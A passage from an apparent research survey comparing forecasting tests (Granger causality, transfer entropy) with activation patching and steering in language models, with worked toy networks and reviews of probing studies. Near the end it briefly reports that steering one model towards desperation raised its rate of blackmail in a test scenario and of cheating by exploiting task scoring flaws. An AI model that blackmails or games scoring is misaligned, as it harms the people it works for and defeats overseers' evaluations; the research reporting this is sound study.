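Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the network's response further downstream, and not from the curve at the patched component itself. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own response had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network's response (0.04), and using it to correct the estimate made matters worse. This does not show that correcting attention is pointless, since Kramár and colleagues' fix removed many of the errors they found in Pythia-12B. Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the approximation, calculated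 for the whole network:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a)$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. If this term is large compared with the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The accuracy of the basic method varies considerably. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most SAE features, but too small in the earliest layers. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components, so patching just those four would remove most of it.

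Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, then running activation patching on the most promising ones. This catches components wrongly rated as important, but doesn't find important ones that the estimates missed. To look for those, they patch random groups of the remaining components.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Showing that A affects B does not show what A represents. In 2020 Atticus Geiger and colleagues began using the same kind of swap, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it adds the first two numbers, stores the sum in an activation A, and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3, 5, the stored sum should be 4, and for 4, 5, 6 it should be 9. If we run the network on 1, 3, 5 but replace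 A with its value from the 4, 5, 6 run, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. A network that instead stored the sum of the last two numbers in A would also add correctly on normal runs, but after the swap it would output 1 + 11 = 12.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, generalise this into a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a complicated network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output:

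$$\text{IIA} = P\big(N_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big)$$

$N$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $b$ is the input they are processing, and $s$ is the input that supplies the swapped value. $A$ is the activation that supposedly plays the role of the algorithm's variable $V$. This test comes closer than a single patch to testing claim (d), that $A$ carries the meaning its label gives it, because the algorithm has to predict the exact result of each swap. The score needs a baseline, because even an activation that the network ignores will score well if many of the chosen swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

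The early experiments swapped whole vectors or sets of neurons. A newer version, the distributed interchange intervention, swaps only a direction or subspace, which researchers often train to make the swaps succeed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared learned directions with swaps of the whole vector and found that this training can produce a direction that works through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses.

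## Why can forecasting and intervention disagree inside a neural network?

A Granger test and an activation patch on the same two signals can give opposite results. The reasons are hard to identify in a trained model because nobody knows the mechanism in advance. They are easier to see in a made-up network small enough to work through by hand.

### A signal that forecasts another without affecting it

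The network takes three unrelated numbers as its input: $u$ and $v$, which have a variance of 1, and $w$, which has a variance of 0.25. Layer 1 computes

$$A = u + w, \qquad B = v, \qquad C = u$$

and layer 2 adds C to B:

$$B' = B + C$$

So B′ is the same signal as B, one layer later. Layer 2 never reads A, which resembles C only because both contain $u$.

Suppose we have recorded A, B and B′ on 200 inputs but do not know the wiring. To test whether A Granger-causes B′, we first forecast B′ from B alone. The error is then whatever C contributed, so its variance is 1. When we add A to the regression, we can use it to estimate C. The best linear estimate is 0.8 × A, which brings the error variance down to 0.2. The residual sums of squares are 200 and 40, and the larger regression has three coefficients, so

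$$F = \frac{(200 - 40)/1}{40/197} = 788$$

A value of about 3.9 would be significant at the 5% level. If the regression described the mechanism, raising A by 1 would raise B′ by 0.8.

Patching A with its value from any other input does not change B′, but raising C by 1 raises B′ by 1. More data would not make the two tests agree more closely. With 20,000 inputs, F would be about 80,000.

The false link disappears if we also record C, because B and C together predict B′ exactly, so adding A cannot improve the forecast. An imperfect estimate of C, perhaps from an SAE feature, does not remove the link. If the estimate has an error variance of 0.1, the forecast's error variance is 0.091 without A and 0.067 with it, and F is still about 71.

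Econometricians would say that A is not conditionally exogenous. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, write this condition as

$$(X_{t-1}, X_{t-2}) \perp \varepsilon_t \mid W_t$$

In words, once we know the controls $W$, we can learn nothing from past values of $X$ about the influences $\varepsilon$ that the regression leaves out. Our regression left out C, and we can infer a good deal about C from A. In *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, White and Lu (2010) proved that when a condition of this kind holds, X Granger-causes Y if and only if X has a corresponding structural effect on Y, meaning that setting X to another value would change Y.

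White and Pettenuzzo add that if X has no structural effect on Y but still Granger-causes it, conditional exogeneity must have failed. Economists can rarely use this result because they rarely know that an effect is absent. In a neural network, an experimenter can patch A, see that B′ does not change, and conclude that the controls omitted a common cause. Mechanistic Validity also treats high transfer entropy with no effect under intervention as a sign of confounding. This inference can be wrong in real models because other components sometimes compensate for the one the experimenter changed.

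### Conditions under which the tests agree

Researchers have proved several theorems about when forecasts recover the true connections. The assumptions vary from one theorem to another, but the main ones are these:

- The records include every common cause of the signals, an assumption known as causal sufficiency.
- No signal affects another within a single time step.
- Effects that travel by different routes do not cancel exactly.
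- No signal is an exact function of the others.

Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, consider an intervention that sets one series to a chosen value at time $t$. They assume that the intervention leaves everything earlier, and every other series at time $t$, unchanged, and that it can affect the future only through the values of the series up to time $t$. If the analysis includes enough series for these assumptions to hold, and X does not Granger-cause Y given all the others, then changing X has no effect on Y one step later. They call the Granger links that do appear "potentially causal" because researchers still have to check the assumptions for the intervention in question.

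In *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) instead treat each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, with all the noise terms independent. They prove that, under some further restrictions, the joint distribution of the variables determines which past values affect which present ones.

A transformer satisfies some of these conditions far better than any economy does, and violates others by construction.

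### Common causes

X can forecast Y without affecting it if a hidden common cause affects X first. Peters and colleagues simulated a hidden series that affects X after one step and Y after two. The Granger test wrongly indicated that X drives Y, because X already contained information from the hidden series that had not yet reached Y. When the hidden series was strongly persistent, the test also indicated a link from Y to X. Similarly, if layer 3 of a transformer computed A from some signal and layer 10 computed B from the same signal, A could forecast B without affecting it.

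A hidden common cause can also create a false link from a signal it does not affect. In an example from Eichler and Didelez, X drives M and M drives Y. A hidden series Z drives M after one step and Y after two. Suppose Z's two effects have strength 1, X's effect on M and M's effect on Y have strength 0.5, and all the noise terms have the same variance. Regressing Y on the past of X, M and Y then gives M a coefficient of 1, twice its real effect, and gives the value of X two steps back a coefficient of −0.25, although X has no direct effect on Y.

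The coefficient on X is negative because M mixes the influence of X with that of Z. Once we know M, a high value of X suggests that less of M came from Z, and so that Y will be lower. Controlling for M therefore creates a negative association between X and Y. The total effect is still correct. According to the regression, raising X by 1 changes Y two steps later by 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the true figure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So a set of controls can be good enough to predict the total effect of patching X on Y while misrepresenting the route by which X affects Y.

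A hidden intermediate step is less of a problem. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, simulated a chain of five signals, each driving the next, and hid the middle one. The Granger test indicated a direct link from the second signal to the fourth, with an F of 19.1 at 2,000 observations and 799.8 at 50,000. The link is indirect, but changing the second signal does change the fourth, so a forecast and a patch would both show an effect.

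A researcher can record every direct cause of what layer 10 of a transformer writes, because the layer reads only from the residual stream just below it, across all token positions. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, so a 100-token prompt gives 76,800 numbers. Few researchers would put all of them into a regression. They are more likely to use a manageable number of features, and a feature that tracks its signal imperfectly acts like a noisy measurement of that signal.

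Elvira's simulations suggest how much harm such noise can do. In one, Elvira recorded all five signals of a system 200,000 times. The system had nine true coefficients, but an ordinary regression produced 50 non-zero ones, and penalizing non-zero coefficients only reduced this to 25. In another, with 500 observations, the Granger test found every true link without noise but only 38% of them at the highest noise level. Interpretability researchers can record activations exactly, so such noise comes from their choice of features, not from the network.

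### Order of computation

Granger noted that sampling too slowly can make a one-way influence look like feedback. Elvira shows that sampling can also add false links. If a chain of influences runs continuously and we sample it at intervals, the first signal will seem to act directly on the third, because its influence has had time to pass through the second between samples.

We know the order in which a transformer computes its activations and can record every step, so we can avoid both problems. A careless choice of recording points can bring them back. In GPT-2, the MLP reads what the attention part of the same layer has just written. If we record the residual stream only once per layer, a feature that the attention part wrote and a feature that the MLP computed from it first appear in the same snapshot. Also recording the stream between the two parts shows the cause before the effect.

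### Copies

In a modified network where $w$ is always zero, A and C both equal $u$, and layer 2 still reads only C.

B and A together predict B′ without error, and so do B and C, because the copies A and C have the same value on every ordinary input. If a regression includes both copies, any two coefficients for them that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. A program that picks the smallest coefficients will give A and C 0.5 each, which is wrong for both. Recording more ordinary inputs therefore can't show which copy the network uses. Patching can, because it gives A and C different values. Raising C by 1 raises B′ by 1, while raising A has no effect.

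In practice, near-copies are almost as bad as exact copies. Suppose that A differs from C by noise with a variance of 0.0001, and that influences left out of the regression add a variance of 0.1 to B′. If A is already in the regression, adding C lowers the error variance only from 0.1001 to 0.1. C's contribution would then need nearly 4,000 inputs to have an even chance of being statistically significant.

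The theorems assume that no signal is an exact copy of another. For continuous variables, Peters and colleagues require a joint probability density, which two copies do not have because their paired values all lie on a line. Eichler and Didelez require the next values to have a density given the past. This excludes any signal that is an exact function of past values, and every activation in a transformer is an exact function of the activations below it.

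Peters and colleagues also give each variable its own noise, while in a transformer all the variation comes from the input. GPT-2, for example, turns each of its 50,257 tokens into 768 numbers. Any 767 of those numbers almost certainly identify the token, and the token determines the last one. So a perfect forecaster that already had 767 of them would gain nothing from the remaining one, even if the next layer used it heavily. A linear regression can't look up tokens this way, so it would still find some links, but which ones it found would depend partly on what a linear model can't predict from the controls.

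Recording the whole state deals with hidden common causes but makes almost everything redundant, so a test that uses every control may find no links at all. A test with few controls can produce false links like the one from A to B′.

One remedy is to add a little independent noise to each activation while the network runs. If we add noise with a variance of 0.01 to A and to C, leaving C out of the regression raises the error variance from 0 to about 0.02, while leaving A out makes no difference, so the forecast now correctly identifies C. However, Eichler and Didelez count drawing a variable from a distribution that the researcher chooses as a kind of intervention, so the regression succeeds because the researcher has intervened on the network.

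### Cancellation

For the last version of the network, let layer 1 also compute $K = -u$, and let layer 2 contain a unit

$$Y = C + K$$

Y is zero on every input, so nothing can improve on a constant forecast of zero. But if we patch C to raise it by 1 and leave K unchanged, Y also rises by 1.

If we change $u$ instead, C and K move in opposite directions and Y stays at zero. Changing C still changes Y, which is claim (b), although nothing the model does on ordinary inputs depends on Y varying. This connection matters to an engineer who is thinking of deleting K, because without K, Y would follow C and have a variance of 1. Someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour as it stands can ignore Y.

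The faithfulness assumption excludes such cases. A distribution is faithful to a set of causal connections if every independence in the data follows from the pattern of connections rather than from the particular strengths of the effects. Peters and colleagues partly rely on a weaker assumption, causal minimality, which requires only that a cause and its effect remain statistically dependent when we control for the effect's other direct causes.

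The difference between faithfulness and minimality matters when K is slightly noisy. Suppose $K = -u + e$, where $e$ has a variance of 0.01. Then $Y = e$, which is unrelated to C, so C alone still doesn't help forecast Y, and faithfulness fails. But if we control for K, the error variance is 0.0099, and adding C reduces it to zero because C and K together determine Y exactly. Minimality therefore holds, and the Granger test detects the link. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) similarly proves, under a set of axioms that do not include faithfulness, that a series has a direct effect on the target if and only if it Granger-causes the target.

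When K is exactly $-u$, controlling for it no longer helps, because K is then just C with the sign reversed. Cancellation makes a test with the right controls fail only when the cancelling signals are also redundant.

In a transformer, a layer can erase a signal from the residual stream only by adding the signal's negative, which it must compute from the signal itself or from something that carries the same information. Cancellation is therefore an ordinary operation in these networks, and the better it works, the less a forecast can detect.

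### Transfer entropy and information flow

So far the forecast has looked like a poor substitute for the patch. Lizier and Prokopenko, in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that the two measure different things and that both are worth having. One is predictive transfer, or how much knowing the source helps to predict the next state of the destination. They measure it with transfer entropy. The other is causal effect, or how much changing the source would alter that next state. For this they use a measure called information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed:

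$$\sum_{s,a,b} p(s)\,p(a \mid do(s))\,p(b \mid do(a,s))\,\log_2 \frac{p(b \mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\,p(b \mid do(a',s))}$$

Here $a$ is the source, $b$ is the destination, and $s$ is the destination's other causes, which the experimenter also sets. The fraction compares the distribution of $b$ when we set $a$ to one value with the average of that distribution over all the values $a$ might take. If setting $a$ doesn't change the distribution of $b$, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero.

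Tian, Hou and colleagues point out in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) that transfer entropy and information flow are both forms of conditional mutual information. Transfer entropy uses probabilities from ordinary observation, while information flow uses probabilities from interventions. In the first version of our network, if the inputs are Gaussian, the transfer entropy from A to B′ is about 1.16 bits and the information flow is zero.

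Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that all update at once by the same rule. They used rule 54, under which a cell flips if at least one of its two neighbours is on and otherwise stays the same. Much of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it and collide.

Some cells in the background repeat the sequence off, off, on, on. The last two states of such a cell are enough to predict the next one, so its neighbours add nothing to the prediction and the transfer entropy is practically zero. Yet the neighbours make the cell flip. If an experimenter switched one of them on at a step when both were off, the cell would flip when it would otherwise have stayed the same. Information flow is therefore substantial throughout the background.

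Averaged over the whole automaton, the information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. The transfer entropy was 0.080 bits with 16 past states of the receiving cell as controls, and 0.193 bits when the controls also included the receiving cell's other neighbour.

Most of the remaining gap came from how much of the cell's past Lizier and Prokopenko controlled for. When they controlled for only one past state instead of 16, the transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. Their advice to control for the destination's whole past applies only to measuring predictive transfer. To approximate a causal effect without intervening, we should control only for the past states that directly affect the next one, along with all the other direct causes. But this requires knowing the direct causes, which is usually what we were trying to find out.

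The measures also disagreed in the other direction. A cell cannot affect another two places away in a single step, and the information flow across two places was zero, but the transfer entropy looked much like the transfer entropy across one place. It fell to zero only once the controls included the cells in between. Lizier and Prokopenko needed their knowledge of the rule to calculate the information flow, because the automaton never produces some of the combinations of states that the calculation requires, just as A and its copy C never differ in our network.

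The case for predictive transfer rests on gliders. Information flow is about the same in gliders as in the background, because every cell follows the same rule, but transfer entropy clearly distinguishes them. At the highest value, 7.93 bits, a neighbour's state made a cell's next state about 240 times more probable than the cell's own past had suggested. Researchers had long regarded gliders as the way these automata carry information, and transfer entropy locates them without needing a prior definition. It also allows the information about a cell's next state to be fully divided into contributions from the cell's own past, from one neighbour, and from the other neighbour given the first.

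This point seems fair for neural networks too. Suppose layer 2 adds C to B with the same weight in two models, but C has a variance of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Raising C by 1 has the same effect in both, but in ordinary use C accounts for half the variance of B′ in the first model and 1% in the second. A researcher who wants to know what the model does with real text would care about that difference. Forecasting would reveal it, but so would patching C with its values from other real inputs, which would produce much smaller changes in the second model.

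Lizier and Prokopenko recommend measuring information flow first, wherever intervention is possible, and then using transfer entropy only on the connections found to be causal. Mechanistic Validity proposes the reverse, using forecasts to choose candidates and patches to check them. This saves experiments, but patching can only remove wrong candidates. It would remove A from a list of signals that affect B′, but the list for the silent unit Y would never include C, because no forecast would have suggested it. The gradient used in attribution patching would find that connection with little compute, since the gradient of Y with respect to C is 1 whether or not Y ever varies.

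## What happens when predictive features in language models are put to an intervention test?

Most intervention experiments on language models test probes that predict labels, not signals that forecast other signals. They show how often a signal that predicts something also affects it, so they are evidence about Granger-style claims only by analogy. None of the studies below compares a graph of which signals forecast which others with a graph of effects found by patching the same model, although two studies of models that reason in hidden steps each provide part of that comparison.

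The test goes back to amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information a probe had identified and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Tiwari and colleagues recount that a property a probe could read well did not necessarily matter for the task. Later researchers added two conditions. The edit has to remove the target property completely, or the test can miss a real effect. It also has to leave unrelated information intact, because changing that information can alter the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use the target property.

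### When steering does nothing

The largest null result comes from Pythia, a family of open language models that EleutherAI released with copies saved during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. For each of four types of short-answer task, Xun trained a probe to predict a target variable from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the designated answer. As a control, Xun added random directions of the same length in the same place.

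From the first checkpoint, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the probes correctly ranked new pairs of examples, one from each class, at least 98% of the time. The models' own answer scores separated the classes much less well at first. The largest model's scores ranked 52% of pairs correctly at the first checkpoint and 91% at the last.

Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the result fell within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range, so the five that fell outside it are not many. Only one of the five, the 12B model at step 8,000, had the intended effect, which was gone by the next checkpoint. The other four had the opposite effect, all within the first 2,000 steps, which is harder to explain by chance.

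Xun concludes that the models represent the variable more and more strongly in their activations while later layers use it less and less. But the edits may have been too weak to show an effect. Each edit added a vector of length 1. In the 12B model, the typical strength of the activations along that vector's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last, so the edit was about 26 times the typical strength at first but less than half of it by the end. Xun reports that edits of other strengths made no difference either, but does not say which strengths were tested.

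The measurements were also too coarse for the larger models. The biggest effect in any model was 0.016 logits, while random directions typically moved the answer by 0.029 logits in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. Under Xun's own rule, effects below this noise floor are unresolved, so we can conclude little either way from the results for the two largest models, including the one positive result. Testing a direction known to change the answer would have helped show whether an edit of this size can have any effect.

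A separate problem is that Xun's figure for the models' use of the variable, at most 0.11% at the end of training, divides a change in logits by a strength in the activations, which has different units. The figure would fall if the activations grew, even if the effect of the push stayed the same.

### A stronger push in the same models

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a much larger edit on Pythia. Their prompts listed six names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting words and a question about one of the names. A probe read the answer from the activations. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the length of the activation vector. They also tried pushing towards the correct answer and in a random direction. The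 table shows how many of Pythia-1.4B's mistakes each push corrected.

| Training step | Mistakes | Towards the probe's answer | Towards the correct answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |

At the last checkpoint, the probe-guided push repaired 64% of the mistakes and raised accuracy on all questions from 32% to 75%. In Pythia-6.9B, it repaired 100 of 182 mistakes, compared with 15 for a random direction. So directions that a probe finds in Pythia can change its answers, at least with a large enough push. Besides the strength of the push, the two studies differ in how easily probes could read the variable. Xun's variable was readable even in the smallest model after 1,000 steps, which suggests that it was closely tied to surface features of the prompt. The name-and-task pairs were much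 harder to read. In the two smallest models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested, the probes ended training with accuracy close to one in six, the rate expected from guessing among the listed tasks.

The middle row shows that a poor probe can also produce a misleading null result, making the model look insensitive to directions that do affect its answers. At step 8,000, pushing towards the probe's answer repaired only 19% of mistakes, while pushing towards the correct answer repaired 80%. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the whole gap comes from mistakes on which the probe was wrong too.

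Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim that the unedited model uses these directions to choose its answers. They also warn against the common conclusion that, when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the model had the information but lost it before the output. The model's scores (logits) for the candidate answers can still contain the information even when a wrong answer scores highest. To check, they trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the candidates' logits. On 193 mistakes at the last checkpoint, the activation decoder recovered the right answer 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%, so they found no sign that the output step had discarded information. However, with only 20 training examples per answer, the decoders may have missed a real difference.

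### Features for a single word

A feature that responds to only one word is a favourable case for an intervention test, because its label is hardly in doubt. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such features in SAEs trained on six language models. They removed one feature at a time wherever it was active and recorded the change in its word's logit. As a control, they removed random features of similar strength from the same SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, the word's logit fell significantly more than in the control.

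Part of this fall occurs because subtracting the feature directly lowers the word's score. Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions resemble the word's vector, and models such as GPT-2 and Gemma use that same vector to score the word at the output. When they used control features that resembled word vectors equally well, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

Most of the effects were small. More than half of the features were for ordinary nouns, and removing one of these lowered its word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of them changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had larger effects, lowering the logit by 0.522 on average, which reduces the odds by about 41%. As with a Granger test on a network, statistical significance does not reliably indicate how large an effect is.

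Measuring only the output would also have undervalued early-layer features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered its word's logit about 13 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. But removing early features changed the following layers much more. This is the difference between claim (b), that changing A changes B, and claim (c), that the model's behaviour depends on A.

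The results varied between families of SAEs. After a removal, the word kept roughly its old rank among the model's predictions (at most double the original number) for 96–98% of features in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, compared with 62–71% in the GemmaScope SAEs for two Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how each family was trained, but the families also belong to different language models, and Llama may contain more copies of the same information. In LlamaScope, other features probably made up for the loss, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. Weak edits are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers removed each feature's whole contribution.

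### Patching a belief

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and produces a symbol at each step, with odds that depend on the current state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is called the belief. The belief changes with every symbol, so it is more like the signals in a Granger test than a fixed label such as "true" is.

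Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave such sequences to the language model Qwen-3-1.7B and trained probes to read the ideal belief from each layer. They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences that implied different hidden states and patched information from one into a run on the other, at the last position. They did this in three ways:

- replacing the whole activation vector;
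- replacing only its eight leading components, the directions in which activations vary most;
- making the smallest change that would cause the probe to read the other sequence's belief.

All three patches usually changed the model's prediction to the one the other belief implies. The third is the strictest test because it changes only what the probe reads, so its success is good evidence that the model uses something close to this belief.

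The exception was sequences in which the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so that a good forecast needed a long history. In the first three layers, the probe could already read the belief well, but even replacing the whole vector at that position did not change the prediction. However, the researchers left all the earlier positions unchanged, and later layers could have recomputed the belief from them. The null result shows that this early copy of the belief did not determine the output, but the model may still have used the same information from elsewhere.

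Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler signal, the forecast based on the latest symbol alone. Probes could read it both in sequences where the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state and in sequences where prediction required a long history. Patching this signal changed predictions almost as well as patching the ideal belief in the first kind of sequence, but had essentially no effect in the second. Whether the model uses a readable signal can therefore depend on the input, and test results from one kind of text may not hold for another.

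In a different model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but every patch failed, even replacing the whole vector. Dai and colleagues count this as another case of information that the model contains but does not use. But replacing the whole vector after the last layer just produces the model's ordinary prediction for the other sequence. If that prediction doesn't match the belief, then the model doesn't follow the belief on ordinary runs either, and we could have learned this from its predictions without patching.

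### Signals that unfold over steps

Some language models reason without writing out their steps. Models trained with Coconut or CODI feed their last hidden vector back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps before answering. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts. Because the model produces them in order, we can try to forecast later ones from earlier ones.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small with six thoughts on two tasks, finding a path through a graph and solving school arithmetic problems. Earlier researchers had decoded Coconut's thoughts on the graph task and found increasing probability on nodes that lead to the goal, which they took as a sign that the model was searching several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that had the same training schedule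 but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors, so the pattern does not depend on feedback.

They then removed all the thoughts and measured accuracy (in per cent).

| Model | Graph task | Graph task without thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

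Removing the thoughts made no difference on the graph task, where the decoded thoughts looked most like a search. Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic when they were removed. In a fourth model, a Coconut trained with its curriculum partly out of order, removing the thoughts raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, so they did affect the answers but made them less accurate.

Aswal and colleagues removed every thought on the graph task, so a weak edit does not explain the null result. A backup route that takes over when the thoughts are missing could still explain it. To check, they patched clean thoughts into runs on a different problem. This restored none of the original answer on the graph task, but on arithmetic in Coconut and CODI, patching all the thoughts together restored more of it than any patch to the prompt.

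They also searched the thoughts for the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive and multiplied the activations along them by up to 100. At high multiples, this changed Coconut's answers on the graph task significantly more often than amplifying random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of thoughts is a matter of degree. It seems clearer to say that claim (b) holds for these thoughts and claim (c) does not. A large enough change to the thoughts changes the answer, but the model's accuracy on ordinary problems does not depend on them.

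The same study contains the closest equivalent here to a Granger test. Aswal and colleagues used a linear regression and a small neural network to forecast each thought from the one to five thoughts before it, and compared the results with copying the previous thought. On the graph task, neither method did meaningfully better than copying for the three models in the table, because their thoughts hardly changed from step to step. On arithmetic, copying failed for Coconut and CODI, and the neural network gave the best forecasts. Copying still worked best for the control model, which lost only five points when its thoughts were removed.

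In these models, the thoughts that were easiest to forecast from the previous one mattered least to the answer. The forecasts correctly indicated a connection between thoughts, since each thought in Coconut and CODI is an input to the next, but they carried no information about whether the answer depends on any of the thoughts. The forecasting test is also not a full Granger test, because it involves no second signal whose past might improve the forecast.

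Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, intervened to measure how much one step influences another, again in Coconut and CODI. They set one of the six thoughts to zero, let the later ones change in response, and decoded the model's answer at each later step to see how much its probabilities had changed. The strongest links often skipped the next step and went to a later one, particularly the last. In ordinary models that write out their reasoning, each step mainly affected the one after it.

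Zeroing a single thought changed the final answer in at least 10–20% of arithmetic problems for several of the models, but usually in less than 10% of commonsense questions. These rates probably understate how much the models rely on their thoughts, because the other five thoughts remained in place and could make up for the missing one. The usual drawback of inserting zeros would instead make the rates too high.

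Together, the two studies have most of what a direct comparison needs, since Li and colleagues have a graph of influences and Aswal and colleagues have forecasts. But the forecasting results are averaged over the number of earlier thoughts used, so we can't tell whether a thought three steps back improves the forecast once we know the latest one. If it does, a Granger test would show a link that skips steps, and we could check it against the skipping links that Li and colleagues found. The comparison would still be inexact because Li and colleagues measured changes in the answer decoded from a later thought, not in the thought itself.

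### When the prediction holds up

In a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the signals that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging its activations and subtracting the average over all the emotions. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to score the activities with Elo, the system used to rate chess players.

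The strength of the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the strength of the "hostile" direction correlated at −0.74. The researchers then added an emotion's direction while the model read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering one of them would make the model choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile".

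Sofroniew and colleagues compared prediction with intervention for 35 emotions in a language model. How well an emotion predicted the model's preferences correlated at 0.85 with how far steering with it changed them. This is a small version of the track record that Leamer found missing in economics.

The 35 results are probably weaker evidence than 35 independent successes would be. The researchers found that the emotion directions differ mainly along a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. If that scale affects preferences, every pleasant emotion will both predict a high score and raise it, so the 35 results largely repeat a single finding. The researchers also chose the 35 to include both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations, which tends to raise the overall correlation.

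The edit was also large, at half the average length of the activation vector, the same proportion that Ravulapalli and Chadha used. The researchers applied it in several middle layers. An edit of that size could disturb the model in many ways, but general damage would not explain why pleasant and unpleasant emotions moved the scores in opposite directions. It is less certain what the edit changed. The researchers steered the words that described the activity, so the model may have represented "format data into tables" as something more enjoyable. The direction would then affect preferences by changing how the model represents the activity, rather than by acting as anything like a mood.

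Steering changed the model's actions as well as its stated preferences. Steering towards desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were scored, while steering towards calm made both less likely.

### Choosing components by prediction or by effect

One established method for choosing which parts of a model to steer is to pick the attention heads from which a probe can best predict the property of interest. *COMPASS* (2026) tested this on maths problems by steering the heads that best predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. On the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. Steering the heads whose contributions most shift the next-token logits instead improved accuracy consistently on several sets of short-answer maths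 problems in three models.

In the first result, the edits to the probe-selected heads had a large effect, but in the wrong direction. Being able to predict correctness from a head does not tell us what will happen if we push the head towards the values it has on correct answers. The edits may also have damaged the model.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, made a similar comparison for behaviours spread over a long response, such as answering in verse. They took pairs of prompts with contrasting responses, measured how much of the difference each component carried from the prompt to the response, and steered the components that carried the most. When they steered only a small set of attention heads, choosing the heads this way worked better than choosing them with probes. They tested three models on refusal, sycophancy (telling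 users what they want to hear) and changes of style.

Both comparisons somewhat favour the winning method, because they judge components by how well they steer the output, and that method selected components for their effect on the output. This is fair if the aim is to steer, but the results are weaker evidence about which components the model normally uses. A head the model relies on may be hard to steer with if other heads can replace it.

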